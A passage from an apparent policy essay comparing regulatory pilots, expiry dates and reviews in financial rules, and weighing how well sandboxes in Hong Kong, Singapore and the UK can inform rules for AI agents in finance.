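| Scheduled review | EU rules on algorithmic trading, due in 2020 | A report eighteen months late and no fundamental change |

Both pilots that ran led to a clear decision, one to extend the change and one to drop it. The expiry dates and reviews mostly led to continuation. Six cases are too few to give a rate, and continuation may have been right, as the price bands seem to work. But the pilots kept similar shares under the old rule, so the SEC could compare the two groups. A review of a rule that applies to everybody has no such comparison group, and the reviewer is often the body that wrote the rule.

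Once firms have built systems for a temporary rule, renewing it is the cheapest course for everyone, even though an expiry date ought to make repeal easier by shifting the work to those who want to keep the rule. The 2010 change also shows a risk of relying on pilots. The SEC had good evidence for abolishing the short-selling limits in 2007, but it had gathered that evidence in calm markets, and it changed its mind after the financial crisis.

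Pilots also need somebody willing to run them. The exchanges that sued over the SEC's fee pilot earned money from the fees it would have tested. As a result, the SEC entered the 2020s without an experiment that might have shown whether a lower fee cap was better. A pilot for agents would be easier to start now, while few companies earn much from any particular design.

Most current experiments with agents are sandboxes. In August, Hong Kong chose 30 financial institutions and 27 technology companies to test 36 uses, including fraud prevention, risk management and customer service (Cheng, 2026, *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*). MAS is setting up a sandbox in which agents will move companies' cash between accounts and make payments with digital money. The FCA offers testing through its AI Lab.

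Researchers have mostly judged sandboxes by how the participating firms fare. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms in the FCA's original sandbox went on to raise about 15 percent more capital. Such findings are little help in judging whether sandboxes change rules. The SFC, at least, has said it intends to base its guidance on agents partly on the sandbox results. But firms volunteer for sandboxes and test a few agents at a time, usually on their own customers, so they are unlikely to discover what happens when hundreds of agents sell together or when a criminal impersonates one.

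Singapore has left itself the clearest opportunity to change course, because MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents. But firms will spend that year preparing for the general guidelines, the first part of which applies from October 2027. If the consultation ends late, firms will have designed their controls for agents before MAS tells them what it wants.
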